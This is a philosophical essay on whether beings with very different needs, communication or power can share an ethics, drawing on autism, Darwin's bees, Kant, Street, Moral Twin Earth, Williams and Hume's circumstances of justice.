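# Whether radically different kinds of beings can share an ethics

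## What it means for different kinds of beings to share an ethics

Moral philosophers mostly write about dealings among adult humans who are roughly alike. Such people have similar needs, understand each other's words and facial expressions fairly easily, and can help or hurt one another to about the same degree. Whether radically different kinds of beings can share an ethics depends on what remains of morality when some of these similarities are missing. The question arises for animals, for infants and people with severe intellectual disabilities, and for hypothetical beings such as intelligent aliens. It also arises, in a much milder form, between autistic and non-autistic people, whose real encounters philosophers can use in their arguments.

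Beardon (2017), in *Autism and Asperger Syndrome in Adults*, describes one such encounter. An autistic man visits a woman who regards him as a friend, tells her that she is looking fat and haggard today, and then hugs her. She is hurt, and later explains that she already knew she was not looking her best and that hearing it from him made her feel worse. He is puzzled that she would be upset to hear something she already knew. Shope (2021), in *Autism, Allocentrism and the Moral Significance of Manners*, retells the story and adds that the man meant the remark and the hug together to show concern and check that she was all right.

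The man hurt a friend, and most people would expect him to say sorry. But to avoid this, he would have had to foresee a reaction that he would not have had himself, which is harder for him than for most of her other friends. She could have asked what he meant before deciding that he was callous. Shope, who is autistic, thinks the code of manners is part of the trouble, since non-autistic people built it around their own sensitivities, but he does not conclude that it is unjust to call the remark rude. It seems fair to say that the man owes her some care about such remarks once he has learned how they affect her, and that she owes him the patience to check what he meant before treating a puzzling act as a wrong.

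Philosophers have a fairly settled vocabulary for such cases, though they differ on some definitions. A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and be answerable for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. The man and his friend are both agents and patients. The philosopher Tom Regan uses "moral patient" more narrowly, for beings that lack the capacities for agency. According to *The Grounds of Moral Status* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and on non-utilitarian views anyone who acts against the resulting reasons without justification wrongs that being. A car doesn't matter for its own sake, so a vandal who scratches one wrongs its owner, not the car.

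The moral community consists of everyone to whom moral duties are owed, whether or not they owe any themselves. A common ethics is more demanding, because it is a set of requirements that both sides have reason to accept and can invoke against each other. A newborn and her parents belong to one moral community, but they have no common ethics yet, because she cannot invoke any requirements against them and they cannot reasonably invoke any against her.

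### Three relations

The weakest moral relation between two parties is one-sided protection, in which one side has duties to the other but the other has none in return. On the view defended in *The Case for Animal Rights* (Regan 2004), humans have this relation to raccoons. Regan argues that raccoons, like people, are "subjects-of-a-life": they perceive, want, remember and anticipate, and what happens to them matters to them. To be cautious, he limits his claim to mentally normal mammals at least a year old, but he allows that other animals may qualify. Every subject-of-a-life has an equal right to respectful treatment, so nobody may use it as a mere resource, however much others would benefit. Regan takes the idea of respect from Kant but drops Kant's restriction of it to beings who can apply moral principles to their own decisions.

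Many philosophers would give the raccoon less protection than Regan does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* describes a family of theories on which an animal's capacity to feel is reason enough not to harm it directly, but its inability to respect others' rights gives it a lower status. None of these theorists expects the raccoon to protect anyone in return. Kant didn't grant animals even this one-sided protection. He objected to cruelty to animals because it could lead people to mistreat other humans, so on his view people have duties concerning the raccoon but no duties to it.

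In mutual forbearance, each side holds back from harm it could do because it expects the other to do the same. Two fishing villages that detest each other might leave each other's nets alone because either could cut the other's nets in a night. Each village must be able to do damage, notice whether the other is holding back, and have some confidence that it will continue to do so. The villagers don't need a common language or respect for one another. Prudence can sustain this arrangement for years even if no one thinks the other village's losses matter for the sake of the people who would bear them.

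Mutual accountability is the strongest relation, in which each side can demand reasons from the other, blame, apologise and forgive. Beardon's two friends could at least reach it, since she can explain why the remark hurt, and he can ask for a better explanation than the first one he gets. Each has to recognise a complaint as a complaint and be able to act differently because of a reason the other gives. A raccoon can do neither of these things, and the villagers can get by without trying to do them.

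One of these relations may therefore need a condition that is irrelevant to another. The villages depend on a rough balance of power, but friends do not, and an infant's helplessness is no reason to withdraw her protection (if anything, it is a reason for more). Accountability requires something like conversation, which the other two relations can do without. Some philosophers hold that moral status must be symmetrical, so that a being can have claims on others only if others can have claims on it. *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this condition would exclude infants, young children and people with the most serious cognitive disabilities. That is a strong objection to requiring symmetry in all moral relations. Symmetry seems much more plausible as a condition on accountability alone, which would leave the infant's claim to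 protection intact.

### Kinds of difference

"Radically different" is also ambiguous. Two beings can differ in what they need, how they perceive and communicate, what motivates them, or how much power they have over each other.

Differences in needs may be less of an obstacle than they seem. Regan grants that people have more, and more varied, sources of satisfaction than other animals, but he argues that the same notions of interest, benefit and harm apply to both. If he is right, a person can understand what is good for a bison without wanting any of it. Differences in perception and communication can cause trouble even between beings with similar needs. Shope cites Cynthia Kim, an autistic writer who dreads friendly phone calls. A phone call offers few cues besides prosody, the variation in tone and rhythm that conveys emotion and shows when a speaker has finished. Kim has difficulty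 picking up prosody, and her own voice has little of it.

These differences vary independently. The man who called his friend haggard was motivated by concern for her, as she would have wanted, but he expressed it in a way she could not easily understand. A swindler understands his victim very well but has bad motives. An employer and an employee may have the same needs, the same first language and equally decent intentions, yet one can ruin the other. Philosophers can combine these features freely in imagined species, such as creatures who love their young and keep their promises but could flatten a city by accident, or harmless ones whose aims no human being can make out.

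So the kind of difference between two beings matters more than how different they are overall. Unequal power mainly threatens forbearance, because the stronger side has less to fear. Failures of communication mainly threaten accountability. Alien motives could undermine either. One-sided protection is the most robust of the three relations, because it requires only that one party be a moral agent and that the other have something at stake.

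### Autism as the main human case

Autism mainly involves differences in communication and perception, and often in needs as well. Psychiatrists diagnose it by two criteria in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual: persistent deficits in social communication and interaction across multiple contexts, and restricted, repetitive patterns of behaviour, interests or activities. *The ethics of autism* (Hens, Robeyns and Schaubroeck, 2019) notes that the manual also requires these traits to cause considerable dysfunction, so not everyone who has them should receive the diagnosis. It cites large surveys that put autism at 1 to 2 per cent of the population in high-income countries.

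People who meet these criteria vary a great deal. Hughes (2020), in *Does the heterogeneity of autism undermine the neurodiversity paradigm?*, points out that one autistic person may have few intelligible words while another speaks fluently but struggles with figurative language. One may flap his hands to cope with too much noise, and another may have an absorbing interest that other people take for an intellectual gift. Hughes thinks "landscape" describes this variety better than "spectrum", which suggests a single line from mild to severe. For similar reasons, many autistic people reject the label "high-functioning", which leads others to underestimate how much support a person needs, and "low-functioning", which leads them to underestimate what a person can do. Researchers have found no single cause, psychological or biological, that accounts for all the traits.

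People have long disputed whether autism is a deficit or a difference. On the medical model of disability, the problem lies in the individual and calls for treatment. On the social model, an impairment becomes a disability only because society fails to provide for it. Advocates of neurodiversity, who regard autism as one way human minds vary, mostly lean towards the social model and deny that autism is a disorder. Some parents reply that articulate adults cannot speak for a child who has no speech and needs a great deal of help. Hughes takes this worry seriously. He argues that even a just society could not meet every need, because resources are limited and a change that helps one group sometimes hinders another. He adds that some sensory and communication difficulties would remain disabling even with every possible support. Autistic self-advocates can answer that many of them had the same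 struggles when they were children, and Hughes accepts that this makes their testimony valuable.

Hens (2021), in *Difference and Disability*, also discusses a relational model, which locates disability in the mismatch between a person's capabilities and the demands of a situation. For example, a blind woman is not disabled when she makes a telephone call. This model seems the most useful for thinking about misunderstandings, since a misunderstanding involves two people. It also fits what the sociologist Damian Milton calls the double empathy problem, the thesis that autistic and non-autistic people each have trouble understanding the other. One can accept all this and still agree with Hughes that some difficulties would persist in any surroundings.

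Hens and her co-authors trace philosophers' interest in autism to two debates, one about whether morality depends on empathy and the other about what makes a person morally responsible. Many psychologists believed that autistic people had trouble working out what others think, but autistic people plainly cared about doing right. Some philosophers concluded that theories which make empathy essential to morality must be mistaken. Others doubted that autistic people were full moral agents. Shope finds this debate strange. He writes that autistic people are obviously members of the moral community, and that the more pressing question is what ethical problems autistic and non-autistic people face in living together and how to deal with them. He is surely right about membership, so a theory that excludes autistic people is mistaken, and the interesting question is where it goes wrong.

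Hens and colleagues also warn that if an argument depends on a trait that only some autistic people have, philosophers might do better to study people with that trait, whether or not they are autistic. The warning applies to the psychology too, since an experiment with fluent adult volunteers may reveal little about people who do not speak.

People also disagree about wording. According to Shope, most autistic people prefer "autistic person" to "person with autism", because the second phrase suggests that autism is separate from the person and that a doctor might remove it. Hens and colleagues use both, to respect as many preferences as they can. For people who are not autistic, Shope favours "allistic", a word from the autistic community. "Neurotypical" is more familiar but less exact, since strictly it also excludes non-autistic people who differ from the norm in some other neurological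 way. "Non-autistic" is a little clumsy, but it covers the right people and needs no explanation.

Comparisons between autistic and non-autistic people offer only limited evidence about stranger beings. Both groups have the same kind of body, start life equally helpless and often grow up in the same families. The differences between them are tiny beside those between any human being and an imagined species, although writers on autism have often used aliens as a comparison, a habit that the philosopher Ian Hacking has examined. Some negative conclusions carry over. If even a few people act well for moral reasons while lacking a capacity that a theory requires of every moral agent, then the theory is false, whatever kind of being it is applied to. It is often hard to establish, though, whether the people in question really lack the capacity. Success in reaching mutual understanding carries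 over much less well, because two groups of human beings may rely on a great deal that they already share, and another species might share none of it.

A common ethics would need some requirements that could bind both kinds of being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assumes this is possible when it counts an intelligent Martian among those who have reason not to harm a being with full moral status, but the assumption needs an argument. Philosophers have also proposed that the parties must be vulnerable enough to each other to make restraint worthwhile, and that they must be able to reciprocate. Other proposed conditions are mutual understanding, a capacity to respond to moral reasons (which may or may not require empathy), the ability to hold one another to account, and rules of conduct that both sides can live with.

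## Whether the same moral requirements could apply to very different minds

Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect approached a human's, but he did not expect every such conscience to resemble ours. If people were raised under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

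Darwin thought that conscience arises because some instincts last longer than others. Hunger passes once an animal has eaten, and the animal can hardly recall it afterwards, but its social instinct never quite goes away. An animal with a good memory will therefore feel discomfort when it remembers putting a passing impulse before the lasting instinct. Once it has language, its companions' opinions about the common good add to the pressure. This mechanism doesn't determine what the lasting instinct is for, so a bee whose lasting instinct was to kill her brothers might feel about sparing one on a passing impulse much as a person feels about having let down a friend.

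*The Times* condemned Darwin's theory for undermining the social order, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project, and the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe complained that his example of the bees reversed social duty. Darwin replied in a later edition that bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick responded more calmly, saying he felt sure that "a superior bee" would look for a milder way to limit the hive's population. Darwin doubted this because he believed that many human societies had limited their own populations by killing infant girls.

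Sidgwick assumed that a cleverer bee would come closer to human morality, and philosophers still disagree about whether he was right. Suppose a worker bee and her brother can both reason and talk, and a human visitor begs her not to kill him. She says she has a duty to kill him because the hive cannot feed him through the winter. (Real workers drive out or kill the drones each autumn.) The visitor says the bee has a duty to spare him. The bee and the visitor certainly want different things, but it is less clear whether they contradict each other, as two people do when they disagree about a date, and whether either of them is mistaken.

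### Kant's law for all rational beings

Immanuel Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being, human or not. In *Kant's Empowering Conception of Hybrid agency*, Bagnoli (2025) quotes his insistence that nobody should look for the ground of obligation in human nature or in the circumstances of the world.

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant reasons roughly as follows. A rational agent acts on maxims, which are principles such as "when I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay, though I know I never can". Some requirements apply to an agent only while she has a particular desire. A woman who wants to lose weight should eat less, but the requirement lapses if she gives up that aim. Moral requirements apply whatever she wants, so their authority cannot come from a desire, even one that every human being happens to have. Once desires are set aside,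 Kant argues, a moral principle can demand only that her maxim be fit to serve as a law for all rational agents. She must therefore act only on maxims that she can at the same time will as universal laws. The lying promise fails this test because nobody would believe such promises if everyone in need made them, and the borrower's plan works only if somebody believes him.

In Kant's account, the moral law applies to any being that can act on a principle and ask itself whether it should, whatever its body, emotions or species. It would apply even to a bee with those abilities. But critics since Hegel have objected that Kant's purely formal test of principles rules out very little, or rules things out only with the help of assumptions about what people need and value.

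The bee illustrates this complaint. Her maxim might be "I will kill my brother when the hive has no further use for him, to save food for the winter". A world in which every worker does this is easy to conceive, since beehives already work that way. Whether she could will such a world depends on what she cares about. Kant argues that a person cannot will universal indifference to others' needs, because he will sometimes need help himself. That argument relies on a fact about human life, and a being that never needed help could consistently will universal indifference. A bee who cares more about the hive than about her own life might likewise will the killing of surplus drones, even supposing she had been born one. The test would then permit her to do what it forbids the visitor to do.

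Kantians can reply that one law may give rise to different duties in different circumstances. A rule against poisoning guests forbids serving peanuts when a guest is allergic to them, but not otherwise. Bagnoli reads Kant in a somewhat similar way. On her reading, the same norms of reason apply to all rational beings, whatever their bodies are like, but they apply in a distinct way to embodied ones, who feel both the law's authority and the pull of self-love. Her point concerns how the law binds human beings more than what it requires of them, so it doesn't answer the objection by itself. Even if a single law lies behind the different duties, that will little reassure the visitor if those duties include killing one's brother.

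A better reply uses another of Kant's formulas, which forbids treating humanity merely as a means. Most Kantians take "humanity" here to mean rational nature, which the talking drone has as much as anyone. On this reading the bee and the visitor do contradict each other, the bee is mistaken, and she could find this out by thinking. Kant defends the formula by arguing that each rational being regards its own existence as an end in itself, for a reason that applies equally to every other rational being. But the bee may not regard her own existence this way. She may think of herself and her brother as parts of the hive, to be sacrificed when the hive needs it. Kant's view supports the visitor's verdict only if being rational is enough to commit the bee to valuing rational beings.

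### Reasons that depend on what an agent values

On the opposing view, an agent's reasons depend on what she already values, and being rational does not commit her to anything so definite. Street (2006) defends a view of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues against realism about value, the claim that at least some truths about what is good, right or worth doing hold independently of everyone's evaluative attitudes. She points out that antirealists can still allow people to be wrong about their own reasons. For example, they might hold that an agent has a reason if she would judge that she had it in reflective equilibrium, after bringing her judgements into the best fit with one another.

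The bee might be wrong by her own standards. Perhaps she has miscounted the honey and there is enough for everyone, or she values her brother's company more than she has admitted. But if her judgement survives every such correction, she really does have reason to kill him. The visitor is also right when he judges that he has reason to save the drone. The two judgements are compatible as claims about the reasons each of them has, but the bee and the visitor are still in practical conflict, and he can accept that she has her reasons while blocking the entrance to the hive.

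Street's argument starts from the influence of natural selection on what people value. Across cultures, people tend to judge that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that someone who has treated them well has given them a reason to return the favour. Street argues that creatures who made the opposite judgements, for instance that altruists deserve punishment or that kinship is a reason to harm someone, would have attacked their own offspring and soon died out. Chimpanzees seem to feel something like the human pull towards a companion who has groomed them or shared food. Street thinks that selection worked on a basic tendency to feel that a situation calls for some response, and that the ability to reflect on such feelings came much later. She doesn't suppose that anyone inherits a complete judgement such as "one ought to help those who help you". She grants that parts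 of this history are speculative, and her conclusion is conditional on its being roughly right.

Realists have to explain how this history relates to the moral truth. If the two are unrelated, human values could be near the truth only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the course. If they are related, the obvious explanation is that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science because the moral truth adds nothing to the explanation. An ancestor who cared for her children left more descendants whether or not she ought to have cared for them.

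A bee philosopher could likewise claim that selection favoured bees who grasped that they ought to kill their surplus brothers. If she and the visitor contradict each other, at most one of them is right, and each would need a reason to think that their own ancestors were the ones lucky enough to evolve true moral beliefs.

Realists have answered Street's Darwinian dilemma in several ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the claim that human attitudes track moral facts against the three main objections to it. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular normative claim is true and the other side if it is false, so evolution gives them no new worries about moral knowledge. The course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a third answer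 as common. If Street's argument refuted realism about reasons for action, it would also refute realism about reasons for belief, and it is hard to accept that what anyone has reason to believe depends on their attitudes. For example, a bee who has just inspected a full honey store has reason to believe that it is full, whatever she values.

This last answer seems to work against the idea that evolution alone refutes realism, but it helps the visitor less. Bees that judged evidence very badly would starve, whereas bees that kill their brothers do very well. Natural selection therefore gives some reason to expect different species to agree about evidence, but no reason to expect them to agree about whether killing brothers is wrong.

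A more direct reply is that some values are mistaken even if they are consistent with one another. Philosophers have imagined characters to make this point, such as a perfectly consistent Caligula who judges that he has reason to torture people for fun. Derek Parfit's best-known character doesn't care about any agony that will come on a future Tuesday. As T. R. Edward sets out the argument, Parfit holds that a person who doesn't care about future agony still has a reason to avoid it. Subjectivism, the view that people have reason only to satisfy their present desires, entails that he has no such reason, so Parfit concludes that subjectivism is false.

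Street calls these characters "ideally coherent eccentrics". In her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, she accepts that they would have the reasons their values imply, but she wants readers to imagine them properly before deciding that this is absurd. Suppose the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports her point that his earlier and later selves would then effectively be at war. A coherent eccentric would be much stranger than an ordinary man with one odd preference.

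The bee is a more believable eccentric than Caligula because her values have a history and a use, and everyone around her shares them. It is also easier to accept that she is not mistaken. Parfit's intuition about agony is hard to give up, but it supports only the claim that an agent has a reason to care about her own suffering, and the visitor needs more than that. The bee could accept this claim and still deny that her brother's suffering gives her a reason to care about it. A realist would need a further argument to show that she was wrong.

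### Whether they would be talking about the same thing

Perhaps the bee and the visitor do not mean the same thing by "duty". If so, they would no more contradict each other than two people who say "it's raining" in different cities. In the early 1990s, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a relevant thought experiment to challenge naturalist moral realism. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* defines this as the view that some moral claims are true, that objective moral facts make them true, and that these facts are natural.

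Many naturalists think moral words refer to whatever causes people to use them in the right way, as philosophers often say of "water". People used "water" for H2O long before they knew any chemistry, because H2O filled their rivers and prompted them to use the word. If a different liquid filled the rivers of another planet, "water" would refer to that liquid there, and an Earthling who said "water is H2O" would not contradict a local who said "water is not H2O".

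Horgan and Timmons then imagine a Moral Twin Earth, a society very like Earth's except that a different property regulates how people use words such as "right" and "good". The blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) illustrates the causal theory by supposing that praise on Earth is regulated by whether an act maximises happiness. "Right" on Earth would then refer to maximising happiness. If respect for certain rules regulates praise on Twin Earth, "right" refers to something else there. If the two peoples quarrelled about whether to break a promise to increase happiness, their quarrel would be merely verbal, like a quarrel over "water". Yet most people who consider the case feel that the quarrel is real. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, explains why this worries naturalists. They hold that natural facts entail the moral facts, but their theory of meaning seems to imply that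 the moral facts could differ between two worlds even if the relevant natural facts did not.

The disagreement at the hive also seems real. Suppose that the colony's survival regulates how bees use "duty", and that the interests of individuals do more to regulate how humans use it. Learning this would not reassure the visitor, because he and the bee are both trying to settle what she should do with the drone, who is still alive. Defining "duty" separately for bees and humans would not end their argument.

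Jorn Sonderholm has argued that intuitions about the case are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons reply to him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Other philosophers say that the example lacks the detail needed to support a verdict. Others accept that the two peoples disagree but deny that their words must share a meaning for them to do so.

If the intuition is sound, a word is moral because people use it to guide action, praise and blame, and two communities can use it this way while applying it to very different acts. Beings with very different values could then share enough moral language to argue with each other. But this would not show that any fact makes one side right. Their disagreement might only be a conflict between plans, like that of neighbours who want to use the same field differently, and Street could accept that. Horgan and Timmons also stipulate that the second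 society is very like the first, so its members deliberate, praise and blame much as humans do, whereas a species that never blamed anyone might have no word that translates as "wrong".

### Williams and the human point of view

Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could judge a moral dispute between different kinds of beings from outside. In *The Human Prejudice* he argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which human beings matter either a great deal or very little. Opponents of speciesism, or favouring one's own species, regard it as a prejudice like racism. Williams replies that favouring humans need only express that they are "more important to us". For example, rescuers who hear that there are people inside a burning building do not first ask how intelligent they are. A philosopher could try to justify the preference by pointing to human language and culture, but would then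 have to say why these are better than the diversity of insects. Williams thinks any answer would just express the same preference again.

Some utilitarians appeal instead to an impartial observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally and who might seem well placed to judge between the visitor and the bee. Williams thinks anyone who really took on all that suffering, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. Peter Singer objected that the observer would take on the world's pleasures as well. Grau (2016) defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?* and thinks the pleasures would be little consolation. Williams's argument about the observer seems one of the weaker parts of his case, since a judge can give weight to suffering without feeling it.

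In Williams's last and better example, benevolent aliens arrive with long experience of running peaceful societies, which has taught them that too much cultural independence leads to instability and injustice. They propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some other peculiarities. Some people would collaborate on principle, and others would resist in the name of humanity. Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to one's species, an intelligible ethical idea that people already rely on without needing to spell it out. The collaborators, he adds, might have no good reply if the aliens fairly concluded that humanity should be removed altogether. He thinks the only question left at that point would be "Which side are you on?"

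Grau quotes Singer's answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer compares loyalty to one's species with loyalty to one's tribe, right or wrong. Julian Savulescu adds that people can value rationality, or object to pain, without believing in any cosmic order. Grau replies that if Savulescu means only that people do value these things, they also value humanity, with as much justification. If he means that pain is bad regardless of what anyone values, he has to argue for that, and there might equally be reasons to care about human beings that don't depend on what anyone values.

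Singer is right that loyalty is not all that matters. It might explain why someone rescues a human child before an alien one, but it would hardly justify killing harmless aliens, and Williams himself allows that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies. But Singer also assumes that one side is right in a sense that doesn't depend on anyone's loyalties, an assumption Street rejects. The visitor can, on Williams's view, plead for the drone out of ordinary human sympathy, without claiming that the bee has overlooked a fact about the universe. She would also understand loyalty to one's own kind, since she has it herself.

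### Sharing truths, reasons and a practice

Williams also argues that even if some moral principles hold for all rational agents, they would not necessarily tell humans and aliens how to live together. The aliens might be kind and fair but so disgusting to look at that the two species could at best agree to a non-aggression pact and keep well apart.

Sharing an ethics could therefore mean sharing moral truths, reasons or a practice. Two kinds of beings share moral truths if the same requirements apply to both, even if neither has noticed. They share reasons if the same considerations count for both. For example, the bee and the visitor would share a reason if the drone's pain gave each of them some reason to spare him. Beings share a practice if they live by some common rules, complain when someone breaks them, and treat complaints as needing an answer. If Kant is right, the bee and the visitor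 already share a moral truth, but they have no shared practice and may never develop one.

A practice could also exist without any shared moral truths. Suppose Street is right, and the values of bees and humans have no basis beyond their two evolutionary histories. The bees want the blossom in a neighboring village's orchard, and the villagers want honey and no stings. They agree that the bees may use the orchard, that the villagers will take a fixed share of the honey, and that nobody will kill anyone on village land, including drones. When a villager takes too much, a bee complains, and he puts the honey back or explains himself. The bees keep the rules for the sake of the hive, and the villagers keep them for the sake of their children. The rules may have begun simply because they were useful, as Hume thought the rules of justice did. The two sides have to agree about some facts, such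 as how much honey is in the jar and what they promised last spring, but neither has to believe that a moral law binds them both.

The bees and the villagers share an ethics only if both have reasons to accept the rules, but their reasons can be quite different.

In its first year, the agreement between the bees and the villagers may well be only a treaty, which the bees would break as soon as it stopped benefiting them. But it could become an ethics. Darwin observed that an animal's social feelings extend to its associates, not to its whole species, and that they sometimes cross species, as between people and dogs. He also thought that habit and the opinion of one's fellows strengthen such feelings. If so, a bee who had kept the agreement for years might come to feel ashamed of breaking it, even when breaking it would benefit her. She would then have a conscience about her dealings with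 the villagers. Like her conscience about the hive, it would not depend on a shared moral truth.

But the drones inside the hive have no part in the agreement, and their sisters go on killing them there. A villager who objects cannot point to any rule the bees have accepted. He can try to persuade them, bargain for a wider rule, or offer the drones refuge in the orchard. He can truthfully add that the bees are making a mistake only if Kant or the realists are right.

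## How power and vulnerability affect mutual forbearance

The bees and the villagers who share an orchard each have a selfish reason to keep their agreement, because bees can sting and villagers can burn a hive. Suppose the villagers acquired suits that no sting could pierce. They could then take all the honey, and would no longer have a selfish reason to leave the bees any. The bees might still claim that half the honey was theirs. David Hume's argument in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), implies that they would be wrong.

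Hume argues that justice exists only because it is useful. By "justice" he mostly means respecting property and keeping promises, and he imagines situations in which such rules would be useless. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would bother to divide it up. People already treat air this way, and where land is plentiful and water scarce, they may own the water but not the land. If everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, nobody would need a promise of help. At the opposite extremes, survivors of a shipwreck may take whatever will save them, no matter who owned it, and a good man who falls among ruffians has to arm himself with any sword he can find. Ordinary life lies between these extremes, so people need rules and can benefit from them.

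John Rawls later called these background facts the "circumstances of justice". Taylor (2014) defines them in *The Circumstances of Justice* as the circumstances that make human cooperation both necessary and possible. The usual list is moderate scarcity, limited generosity and, more controversially, rough equality of power. Philosophers take the last from a single paragraph of Hume's.

### Hume's powerless creatures

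In that paragraph Hume imagines a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it could never resist, or make humans "feel the effects of their resentment", whatever humans did to it. Hume thinks humans would owe these creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity, by which he means something like benevolence. But he thinks humans would owe them no justice, and they could have no rights or property.

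Hume seems to reason that rules of justice bind people only where the rules are useful, and that they are useful where people who take whatever they want will suffer some inconvenience for it. On this reasoning, humans who took things from these creatures would suffer none, since the creatures would have to hand over anything humans asked for. The rules would therefore be useless, and without them the creatures would keep their possessions only as long as humans let them. Nor would the two species form a society, which Hume thinks requires a degree of equality.

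The weak point in Hume's argument is the word "useful", since rules against taking the creatures' food would be very useful to the creatures. Hume says that justice depends on its usefulness to the public, but here he counts only its usefulness to the strong. He could reply that the creatures are not part of the public because they are not part of society, but he would then need a reason other than their weakness for leaving them out.

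In *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, Cruise (2020) argues that Hume never meant to make equal strength a requirement for justice. For both scarcity and generosity, Hume describes two opposite extremes at which justice lapses, so Cruise expects two extremes here too. Cruise finds the second one two paragraphs later, where Hume imagines human beings who can each survive and reproduce alone, and who would also have no use for justice. On Cruise's reading, the weak creatures depend completely on humans, the solitary beings depend on nobody, and justice applies in between, where each side needs the other. Cruise also points out that many animals are at least as strong as people, yet Hume puts animals in the same position as the weak creatures.

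This explains the case of the solitary beings well, but masters often depend on the people they dominate. Hume's creatures obey orders, so humans could rely heavily on their work. That would help the creatures only if they could refuse to work, and Hume stipulates that they can't resist. Mutual dependence seems to matter mainly because it lets each side withhold something the other wants, which is a form of power.

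Zagorac (2015) argues in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* that gentle usage is better than nothing but not enough. Hume's humanity is a feeling that may not lead to action, and people act on it mostly for those close to them. It requires the strong to be considerate but not to give up any power, and it lets them decide what is good for the weak. Zagorac discusses an example of Michael Ridge's in which travellers with advanced technology find rational beings whose planet is about to suffer an ecological disaster. The beings refuse to leave, though they would live just as well elsewhere, so the travellers move them by force. The travellers are being kind, and on Hume's account the beings have no right to refuse.

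### Mistakes about who is powerless

Hume says animals are plainly in the position of his imagined species. He then discusses two human cases, the first of which is colonialism. Europeans' great superiority over "barbarous Indians", he writes, "tempted us to imagine ourselves" as far above them as humans are above animals, and Europeans threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests he thought the comparison was mistaken. Colonised peoples could bargain, make treaties and fight back, even if they often lost.

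Hume's criticism is limited, though. He still takes European superiority for granted, and if the colonised had been as weak as Europeans supposed, his argument would have left them with only a claim to kindness. His own example also suggests that this claim might have done little to protect them. The belief that made justice seem unnecessary also led Europeans to abandon humanity, which was supposed to remain as a restraint in the case of the imagined species.

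Hume continues that in many nations men have reduced women to something like slavery and made them unable to own property. He thinks men acting together are physically strong enough to maintain this "severe tyranny" anywhere, but that women can commonly break up the alliance by their "insinuation, address, and charms" and so share in society's rights. *The Humean Female* (1976) objects that Hume grants women these rights only out of humanity and because of their charms. Rights held on those terms would be insecure, particularly for a woman whom the men around her did not find charming.

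Hume does not draw another lesson from this case. A woman who cannot own anything may well be powerless, but the law has made her so. Using her present power to decide whether men owe her justice would treat the result of an injustice as an excuse for it. Those who make such judgements also tend to be the stronger party and benefit from finding the others inferior, so they should need very good evidence before trusting that finding. Zagorac reports Brian Barry's point that human beings could themselves be the weak species if they met one with much better technology.

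Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, argues that Hume had women in mind all along when he later made equality of power a condition of justice. His earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* did not mention this condition, but it had a chapter on the special duties of chastity and modesty that society imposed on women. It was natural for him to wonder afterwards whether women had been parties to these conventions or men had simply made them. Baier thinks the equality that matters in the later book is the ability to make one's resentment felt. She also resists the conclusion that rules made by the strong can never protect the weak. Children make no laws, but adults can agree on laws that give children rights. On her charitable reading, Hume means only that the weak cannot depend on the strong to make such laws.

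In *Hume on Justice as a Virtue*, Vaccari (2023) reports Baier's view that isolated inferiors can join together when their superiors need their recognition, and can then make their resentment felt as a group. Vaccari also says that resentment deters injustice only if the injured party can act on it, and otherwise just adds the pain of frustrated anger to the original injury. This seems right, and it means that whether beings are powerless depends partly on how they are organised.

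Thomas Reid, one of Hume's earliest critics, raised a difficulty for any such account. To resent something is to feel that it was unjust, so resentment seems to presuppose the justice it is supposed to help explain. Hume could reply that resentment is an instinct, which he lists alongside hunger and thirst, so a creature might want to hit back at whoever hurt it long before anyone had invented property. It could be angry that its dinner was snatched before it had any idea that the dinner was rightfully its own. Vaccari (2016) argues that resentment begins as an antisocial passion and later comes to support respect for property.

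### Hart's five truisms

Hume says oddly little about killing in the *Enquiry*, though he treats murder as an injustice in his *History of England*, as a review of Baier's later book *The Cautious Jealous Virtue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart starts from violence. In "Laws and Morals", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he asks what rules any society must have if its members want to survive. He calls them the "minimum content" of natural law and derives them from five facts about human beings and their world. These facts are truisms, but none is a necessary truth, so the argument is useful for thinking about other kinds of beings.

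The first truism is that people are vulnerable to attack and sometimes inclined to attack each other, so they need rules against killing and bodily harm. Hart notes that some animals have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own kind, and others have no organs to attack with. If people became like these animals, one obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear, though they might still want other rules, since they could still starve or lose their savings. Hart imagines this change happening to everyone. If only one of two species had shells, the soft-bodied species would need the rule just as much as before, but the armoured one would lose its selfish reason to accept it.

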